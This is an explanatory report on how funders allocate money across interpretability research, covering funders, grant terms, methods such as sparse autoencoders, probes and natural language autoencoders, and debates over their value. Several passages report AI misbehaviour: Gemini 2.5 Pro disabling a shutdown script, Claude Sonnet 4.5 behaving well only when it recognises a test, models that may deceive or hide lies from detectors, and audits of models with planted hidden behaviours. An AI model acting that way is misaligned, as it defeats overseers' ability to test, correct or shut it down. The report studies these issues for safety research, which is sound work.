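# How funders should allocate money across interpretability research programs

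## Interpretability research, its funders and the choice they face

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, but nobody writes down the rules it follows. Its developers can read every weight and every activation (the intermediate numbers the network computes while answering a question) and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

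The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tries to recover the algorithms that a network's weights carry out, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* compares this to doing biology with home-made microscopes and to reverse-engineering software. A persistent obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated things and is hard to interpret by itself. To address this, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many "features", few of which are active at once. Anthropic found millions of features in one of its commercial models. Other researchers skip this decomposition and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen concept,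 such as falsehood, in a model's activity. Each of these lines of work is a research program, with shared methods and aims, and researchers disagree about which programs work.

The main hope for interpretability research is that it will make AI safer. Anthropic wants to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. The Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts lie detection first among its interpretability topics, arguing that many risks from future systems would shrink if people could be sure those systems were honest. It also hopes that researchers will learn to change a model's internal "beliefs" directly, for instance to test how the model acts when it does not suspect a test. But the fund concedes that no method of intervening inside a model has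 yet proved reliable enough to become a central technique, and that today's methods may fail on future models. Anthropic warns applicants in its advertisement that "the first textbook is years away".

### What the research consumes

Interpretability research requires people who can run experiments on neural networks, and they are expensive to hire. One Anthropic job advertisement lists a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000, plus equity. By June 2026, a job-board copy of it listed a range of $350,000 to $850,000.

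Interpretability research also needs computing power. To study a model's activations, a researcher has to run the model on a great deal of text, store those activations and often train further networks on them. The Alignment Project lists the cost of current techniques among the reasons they may not last, and asks for ways to get similar value from sparse autoencoders at a fraction of the expense. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, says in *Compute Cluster* that the expense of running large models keeps many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work at all. It offers free time on a cluster of 80 A100s, which are Nvidia processors built for AI.

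Interpretability research also needs access to a model's internals, which money alone does not buy. Companies normally sell the use of their best models through an interface that returns text and keeps the weights private, so outside researchers can test the models' behaviour but cannot read their activations. To do that, they need to work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or come to an arrangement with a company. The strongest open-weight models trail the strongest private ones by some months, so outsiders usually study a slightly older kind of system than the one they worry about.

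### Who pays in 2026

Nobody publishes a total for worldwide spending on interpretability. Most of the figures that funders publish cover a broader field, either AI safety as a whole or alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

The largest spenders are probably the companies that build the models. In another advertisement, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company calls interpretability one of its "core research bets" on safety. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists dedicated teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of the three publishes its team's budget, so outsiders can only estimate from pay. Ten scientists at the bottom of Anthropic's earlier range would cost $3.15 million a year before equity or computing. Investors have also put money in. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability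 tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki.

Some AI companies fund outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Thinking Machines, a younger company, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its own model-training service for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

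Among philanthropies, Coefficient Giving dominates. It used the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, and has directed more than $4 billion in grants to all causes since 2014, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026), a summary for the university's faculty. Its technical AI safety team alone made over $150 million in grants in 2025, a figure that appears in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a training organisation that places junior people with the team. How much of that went to interpretability is unknown. The widest survey of the field's donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026. Six of its rows, all for AI safety in general, give a sense of scale:

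| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
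| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Virtual fund financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

These numbers are rough. The Longview forecast doubles the growth in a running total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. The rows add up to about $535 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026. Any field would find it hard to absorb a threefold rise in a year, which affects the later argument about what an extra dollar buys.

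Individual grants vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to pay for interpretability research, free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship scheme. The whole group therefore receives $368,500 a year, which is within Anthropic's advertised pay range for one scientist. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed far more to Resolution, a new nonprofit laboratory for alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing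 needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution works on alignment broadly, so the grant does not count as interpretability money, but it is about 217 times the size of the grant to Geiger's group.

Governments began funding this research later. The UK's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners have since raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 8% of the applications. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project also offered cloud computing, according to The Alignment Project.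 Interpretability is one of many topics it covers, along with learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and AISI does not split the money by field.

The main US scheme is AI Forge, which the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced on June 1, 2026. DARPA (2026) traces it to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for government work on interpretability, on control of AI systems and on their resistance to attack. Representatives of eight leading AI companies helped shape its research challenges at a workshop in January 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, companies, universities and government will jointly choose and fund university-led projects through a forum that a nonprofit runs. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities for information. By the second cycle, the interpretability challenges had narrowed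 to two, predicting failures and establishing what caused them, according to GovSignals, which hosts the scheme's online portal.

DARPA gives no funding total for AI Forge. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a post on a grant-search company's blog, puts individual projects at $750,000 to $3 million. NSF requested $655.23 million for all AI in fiscal 2026, but it broke the sum down by directorate, so the share for interpretability isn't shown.

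### The Schmidt Sciences pilot

One funding scheme is specifically for interpretability and has public terms. In spring 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a pilot, with a deadline of May 26 and decisions due in the summer. Applicants could request between $300,000 and $1 million over one to three years, and even a one-year project could request the full $1 million. Schmidt capped overheads at 10 percent. Applicants could choose between money for computing and time on Schmidt's own machines.

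Schmidt wanted methods that detect when a language model deceives its users, and methods that steer the model away from doing so. It defined deceptive behaviour broadly, as a gap between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best, with examples ranging from false confidence and flattery to tampering with evidence. Winning methods would have to outperform a baseline, a simpler method used for comparison. Here the baseline was any technique that works without access to the model's weights, such as questioning the model and reading its replies. This requirement is demanding, because a probe that catches 90 percent of lies would fail it if a second language model caught 92 percent by reading the same conversation.

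In its call, Schmidt ruled out work on better training objectives for sparse autoencoders unless the applicants measured its effect on monitoring or steering a model. It also ruled out general-purpose auditing and forecasts of how models generalise, unless they bore explicitly on deception. It welcomed some negative results, in particular evidence that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability.

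Schmidt Sciences wrote near the top of the call that signs of meaningful progress "may unlock a significantly larger investment", and this may be the sentence that matters most to applicants. It makes the pilot an informal case of staged funding, in which a small first grant is followed by a larger one if set evidence appears. The pilot is only an informal case because Schmidt named neither the evidence nor the later sum. Applicants whose plans were too large for the pilot could apply in the same months to a broader Schmidt Sciences call, Science of Trustworthy AI, which had a tier of $1 million to $5 million or more.

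### Two decisions, often taken as one

In the pilot, Schmidt chose to support detection and steering of deception rather than the general improvement of sparse autoencoders. It also chose to fund specified projects of at most three years, based on written proposals that its staff and outside reviewers score on six criteria. This second choice is the funding mechanism, the rule by which a funder awards money, including who decides, on what evidence, for how long and on what terms. Two foundations can choose the same research program but different mechanisms. If both want better lie detectors, one might have a panel of professors rank proposals, while the other might promise $1 million to the first team whose detector passes a published test.

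The pilot uses project grants, the most common funding mechanism in science. In a partial lottery, reviewers screen the proposals and the funder draws lots among some of those that pass. A funder can also let program officers, employees with discretion over which work to support, make the choice. It can give a researcher an investigator award, which is long, flexible funding with no fixed project. It can offer a prize for a result, or pay for a whole nonprofit laboratory. Almost any of these mechanisms could serve almost any research program in interpretability, so it helps to choose the program and the mechanism separately. A funder that treats them as one decision learns little from failure. If the Schmidt grants produce nothing that beats the baselines, the methods might be weak, the reviewers might have picked the wrong teams, or three years and $1 million might have been too little.

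Judging either decision requires two further ideas. The first is the counterfactual return on a grant, which is the difference between what happened with the money and what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation spends $500,000 on a university group that builds a good lie detector, and Anthropic would have published an equivalent one six months later. The return is having the detector six months earlier, plus whatever the group's students learned. Such overlap is more likely in interpretability than in most sciences because large company laboratories work on the same problems, and it is hard to foresee because they are secretive about their current work.

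The marginal return is the value that the next dollar adds to a research program, and it can differ sharply from the average return. Suppose one program has $5 million and produces ten useful results a year, while a second has $1 million and produces one. The first produces twice as many results per dollar. But if another $1 million would add half a result a year to the first program and a whole result to the second, the second should get the money. Philanthropic spending on AI safety may triple within a year, and a funder who judges programs only by their past results could easily give large sums to those that can no longer use it well.

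### Why the evidence comes from biomedicine, and what could break the comparison

Most research on how well funding mechanisms work is about biomedicine, largely because it has the records such research needs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has for decades spent heavily on research, now tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on grants. Its reviewers score applications numerically, so economists can compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Public databases link grants to papers, and papers to patents and drugs. Interpretability has no similar records. It probably has only hundreds of full-time researchers, its dedicated funding schemes are a year or two old, and most of its funders have run too few rounds to compare.

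Evidence from other fields is better than none, but some of it applies to interpretability more readily than the rest. The finding that reviewers disagree about the same proposal depends on how people read proposals, so there is no obvious reason why it should hold only in biology. Findings about how much output a dollar buys, or how long an award should last, depend on the field, and five differences between interpretability and the fields studied affect how well they apply.

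Interpretability changes faster than biomedical research. Anthropic's team went from decomposing a very small language model in 2023 to finding millions of features in a commercial one in 2024, and in 2025 it traced how a later model plans ahead and reasons in several steps. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. An R01, the NIH's standard project grant, usually runs for four or five years, and a project of that length fixed in 2022 would have run through several changes of method. This might favour awards to people, who can change direction, or it might make any long commitment a poor bet, and biomedical results cannot settle which. Delay also does more harm in interpretability. NIH applicants commonly wait most of a year for money. Coefficient's technical safety call has a budget of roughly $40 million and includes interpretability. According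 to Granted AI, a grant-search service, applicants to the call submit a 300-word inquiry, get a reply within two weeks and receive a decision about two months after that.

Studies of biomedical funding usually measure success by journal articles, citations and patents. Interpretability researchers, however, publish preprints (papers released before any journal reviews them), blog posts and code, and some findings never become papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), for example, includes minor points that the team shared because "we're unlikely to ever write a paper about them". A study that counted journal articles would miss much of the field's output, and would miss more of it in company laboratories than in universities.

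Because companies pay so much, an interpretability grant may affect where a researcher works more than whether the research gets done. The smallest award in Schmidt's pilot, $300,000, would not cover one year of the lowest base salary in Anthropic's advertisement. Biomedical scientists can leave for industry too, but a drug company rarely offers a doctoral student several times a professor's pay to continue nearly the same research. Keeping a researcher at a university is sometimes worth the money, since researchers there can publish what a company would keep private, but studies of NIH grants measure a different benefit.

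Computing costs in interpretability have no close parallel in the biomedical studies. The amount of computing researchers have determines which models they can study, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Two grants of the same dollar value can therefore differ greatly in worth if one comes with machines or with a company's permission to look inside its models, and a comparison of funding mechanisms that counts only dollars would miss this difference. Because computing matters this much, Schmidt, AISI and Thinking Machines all offer it in some form.

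Finally, there is the shortage of senior researchers. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, who repeatedly said that organisations lacked people able to supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality falls, even where money is plentiful. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a measurement. They cover all of AI safety, and MATS has a stake in how others see the talent supply because it trains people. The claim is still plausible for interpretability, which is smaller and younger than the field MATS surveyed. If it is right, marginal returns will fall sooner than in biomedicine, because funding will grow while the number of supervisors stays fixed. Senior researchers are also the obvious reviewers, but there are so few that they will often be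 judging collaborators, rivals or former students. The small pool of researchers also makes a controlled trial difficult. A funder that randomly assigned interpretability applicants to two mechanisms might have only a few dozen in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

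## The competing research programs and the evidence for each

Funders have better evidence for choosing among interpretability research programs than they had in 2024, because researchers have since tested their methods against simpler ones on practical tasks. Much of the field's effort had gone into reverse-engineering models by breaking their activity into features and working out how those features interact, and this program did badly in several of the tests. Other researchers use probes to look for one concept at a time, trace behaviour back to training, build models that are easier to understand from the start, or train AI systems to explain other AI systems.

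### Features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer its activity for one token is a list of a few thousand numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder converts x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the features, and then tries to rebuild x from z. In one common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

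where x̂ is the rebuilt list, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that number. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand or that the model really uses. Researchers hope to get both anyway. They then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, or they ask another language model to do the labelling.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained to reproduce what the model's neurons compute. Substituting the transcoder for those neurons produces a "replacement model" made of features. For a single prompt, the researchers graph which features increased or decreased the activation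 of others on the way to the output, and keep only the most influential parts. They then suppress or boost those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The method's best results come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. Either fact would be hard to establish from the model's output alone.

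But these are selected successes, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of the model's computation. In a small research model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The method fills such gaps with correction terms that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Labels can also be wrong, and researchers can't check features for refusal or deception against every possible case, as they can for addition. When Ameisen and colleagues ran that check on addition features, they found that they had misread some. One feature they had taken to represent sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

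The computing is affordable for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for the version with 2 billion weights, and 3,844 hours for the version with 9 billion. At an assumed $4 an hour, the larger job costs about $15,000. Because the cost rises so steeply between the two, frontier models could cost far more. Researchers also have to read the graphs, which often have hundreds of nodes after pruning. Outsiders don't have to build the software, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open-weight models. The program will have succeeded when its graphs let researchers predict how a model will behave on most prompts they haven't tried.

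### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they helped with a task that people outside the field would care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on these unfamiliar examples because they thought a detector that relies on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

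Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the gap came from information the autoencoders lost, since a probe applied to their reconstructed activations did worse than one applied to the originals. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

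This comparison slightly understates the value of sparse autoencoders. One autoencoder feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned the data, which improved the probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could expose such flaws about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their account of the project, reports that early wins for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, is an author of both that team's study and this one, so the two are less independent than they look.

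*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a broader test by a Stanford-led group, compared how well different methods detect a concept in text and steer a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each steered answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

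| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
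| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Learns to classify labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detecting concepts, higher than the sparse autoencoders. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.917. Many features evidently had the wrong labels. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

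Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on how features are labeled. They matched autoencoder features to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches after filtering. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. This is a real improvement, but it partly reflects the choice of concepts that had a good feature in the autoencoder. A developer who needs to control one particular concept may find that it has no such feature. Jørgensen and Hansen see more use for sparse autoencoders in research than in products, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model.

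Other work from 2026 casts doubt on whether the features are real parts of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. On real models, partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones. Paulo and Belrose, whose work Jørgensen and Hansen cite, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can perform well even if another training run would not reproduce its features. When two runs produce different features, neither set is likely to match the concepts the model itself uses.

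Anthropic has continued to work on sparse autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), writing in *Circuits Updates* in June, described a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. There is a reasonable case for this work, since even DeepMind's team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for. A funder could sensibly pay for that use, but the evidence gives much less reason to fund general improvements to the method in the hope of a complete inventory of a model's concepts.

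### Probes and steering

Probes are cheap. They read activations that the model computes anyway, and the 144 training examples AxBench used per concept cost less than a cent to generate. Steering is nearly as simple. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, then add or subtract it while the model runs.

The strongest evidence for steering comes from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda's team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The original tests had stopped measuring what Anthropic wanted to know, and steering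 partly fixed this.

The worst result comes from AxBench, where the direction learned by a linear probe was excellent for detecting a concept but almost useless for steering, scoring 0.098. A direction that reveals a concept therefore may not control it. For safety, the need for labelled examples is a bigger weakness. People can easily label harmful requests, but nobody has a collection of strategic lies told by a future model. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, and so pass its benchmark while missing real deception. Probes would succeed if they beat the Schmidt pilot's baselines, which work from outside the model, on deception that nobody planted for the test.

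### AI systems that explain other models

Since late 2025, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. These models matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on tests of model auditing, but training them requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, removed that requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation more accurate. The fraction of variance explained reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation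 and 1 is the score for a perfect copy.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it had decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. The descriptions also revealed cases where the model seemed to suspect a test without mentioning it. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents with this tool were better at finding the root cause.

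However, the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce can contain invented details. Given text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. The Anthropic team therefore reads for themes and repeated claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by extending the method, but found that long training can worsen performance on some auditing tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a deeper objection in its title. A description might contain enough information to identify the right activation without explaining what the model is doing. The method is also expensive because it requires training two more large networks for each model studied, although Anthropic has released trained versions for popular open-weight models.

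The most awkward result for interpretability as a whole comes from *AuditBench* (2026), which tested an AI investigator on 56 models with hidden behaviours. The investigator did best with black-box tools, which work without access to a model's internals, and especially with helper models that wrote varied prompts. Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the investigator. *AuditBench* appeared in February, three months before Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's result was more favourable, but it came from one misaligned model. A convincing success would be an investigator that finds more with access to a model's internals than without it, across many models whose faults arose by accident.

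### Training data and models built to be interpretable

Another way to explain a behaviour is to find what in training produced it. The direct test is to delete the suspect documents, retrain the model and compare. Retraining a large model for every question costs far too much, so researchers estimate the effect of documents mathematically, or compare versions of the model saved at different points in training. The Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6 show why this is useful, since a developer who finds the bad data can remove it. The main obstacle for outside grantees is access to training data. Only someone with Anthropic's data could have confirmed the cause of the Russian replies, and companies rarely share such data, so a university group would need a fully open model or a company partner. Interpretability tools may replace some of this work. In the exercise with the deliberately misaligned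 model, Anthropic's agents could succeed without the training data that agents in earlier work had needed. This program would succeed if researchers could identify the documents that cause a fault and fix it by removing them.

Some researchers want to train models that are easier to interpret in the first place. One design is the weight-sparse transformer, in which training sets most of the connections to zero, so that each remaining part has few inputs to trace. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) features the design on Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring the insides of models. Weight-sparse transformers avoid a weakness of circuit tracing, because researchers study the model itself instead of a replacement that may work differently. But companies currently sell ordinary models, and they have little reason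 to switch if sparse ones cost much more to train for the same ability. What researchers learn from sparse models may also not apply to ordinary ones. The program's success therefore depends on price and performance as well as interpretability, and a small academic grant can test only interpretability.

### The dispute over practical goals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgency in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argues that people can't stop AI progress but can steer it. He says training might produce models that deceive and seek power, and that researchers can't catch them in the act without seeing their internal reasoning. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*. Anthropic's later audits support his claim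 that interpretability can find hidden problems. But tools that invent details, or that give insight on only a quarter of prompts, are still well short of reliable detection, and the 2027 deadline is close.

Nanda agrees that the work matters but has changed his mind about how to do it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises his view as that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. In the team's own example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused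 it. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team never needed to look inside it. For open-ended projects, they suggest checking for signs of progress after about two weeks.

Defenders of ambitious reverse-engineering reply that the pragmatic approach gives up the most valuable possible result. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that fully understanding a model could yield guarantees, such as proof that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what comparable gain the pragmatic approach could offer. One commenter on the DeepMind essay doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, and thought that demanding a plan for impact steers people away from important science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to selecting methods by their performance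 on practical tasks. It argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so this selection will keep whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding.

Nanda's team accepts part of this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they want some of it to continue. They think the next researcher to join should lean practical, because researchers already find curiosity-driven work the most attractive. They also argue that a proxy task, such as discovering a goal hidden in a model, can measure understanding. This is a good answer to the charge that metrics crowd out understanding, but a weaker answer to the point about Newton, because a theory may not pass any test in its first years.

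Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is one of two long-standing sceptics who think the field should have seen the trouble coming. He left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because he doubted the mechanistic approach. In a comment under the DeepMind essay, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship". He doubts reverse-engineering from small parts upwards, and has helped to develop methods that start from whole patterns of activity. One of these, linear artificial tomography, scored 0.127 for steering in AxBench, slightly below sparse autoencoders, so the failure of the mechanistic approach did not vindicate this alternative.

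Stephen Casper of MIT has made a different complaint, that interpretability researchers too rarely show that their tools are useful to engineers. The DeepMind essay credits him among the people who made its points earlier. Casper has not given up on the field, and he co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities.

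Christopher Potts of Stanford answers the sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* with a list of practical successes. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a rival type of network. Potts has also published bad results for interpretability, as a co-author of AxBench. But most of the successes he lists made AI systems more capable, and a funder who wants safer systems needs a different kind of evidence.

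### Can it work, will it work in time, and would it help?

Much of this dispute mixes three uncertainties that a funder should estimate separately. A method may never work, it may work too late, or it may work in time and still not reduce risk. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of working, a 40% chance of being ready in time if it works, and a 50% chance of reducing risk if it is ready in time. Its overall chance of reducing risk is 10%, and a grant that raises its chance of being ready in time from 40% to 80% would double that to 20%.

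There are serious doubts about whether full reverse-engineering will work and whether it can be finished in time. The error terms and unstable features suggest it may not work, and very powerful AI may arrive soon, which is part of Nanda's argument for practical goals. But AI could also shorten the research. Lin and colleagues say that with current models, starting an interpretability project often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt. That helps most where a computer can check the answer, and much less where people disagree about what a good explanation is.

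Probes already work on some tasks and could be used immediately, but they might not work against a model that deceives in ways absent from the probes' training examples. Sparse models could work technically and still not improve safety if no company adopts them. Whether a working method reduces risk also depends on people outside the research program. A lie detector doesn't help if the company ignores its warnings, and if developers train a model until the detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to hide its lies better. Hardly any experiments on interpretability methods measure whether people use them in ways that reduce risk. The Sonnet 4.5 result was useful because it showed that a test had failed, but how much it improved safety depends on what Anthropic did next.

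### Assumptions that several programs share

Funding several programs spreads risk only if they can fail independently. Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and transcoders all rely heavily on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activations. Wu and colleagues call this an important assumption in much of the field, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that some researchers contest it. The success of linear probes is good evidence that the hypothesis holds for some concepts. If it fails for complicated ones, such as a long-term plan to deceive, all four methods could miss them.

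Natural language autoencoders need no dictionary of directions, so they could still work despite that failure. But they rely on one language model to interpret another, as do AI investigators and automatic labels for sparse autoencoders. If the interpreting models have a blind spot, all three methods could share it. Words may also capture some thoughts poorly. In July 2026, according to an abstract relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If dangerous behaviour can arise in the automatic part, tools that are best at finding what a model could put into words may miss it.

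Work on training data relies on fewer of these assumptions, because researchers can test a suspected cause by changing the data and observing how the model behaves. Sparse models have a different weakness, their cost. Both approaches, like nearly everything else in the field, would still be less useful if future AI systems learned or computed very differently from today's language models.

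## Project grants chosen by peer review

A foundation that has decided to support work on probes still has to choose among applicants. Most funders of science choose by peer review, in which applicants submit written proposals, other researchers score them, and the money goes to those with the best scores. The evidence on how well this works comes mainly from the NIH, which bases nearly all its funding decisions on such scores.

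### One proposal, from call to renewal

Suppose a university group wants to test whether probes can catch lies that nobody planted in a model. The process begins with the funder's call for proposals. Schmidt's call ruled out most work on training objectives for sparse autoencoders, so reviewers didn't have to judge that work. A funder that knows what it needs can say so in the call, but reviewers can't make up for a call for the wrong work.

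The group then writes its plan. It knows the project better than anyone else, but it also has a reason to exaggerate. If it expects reviewers to dislike risk, it may propose a safer project than the one it wants to do, so the reviewers will never see the better idea.

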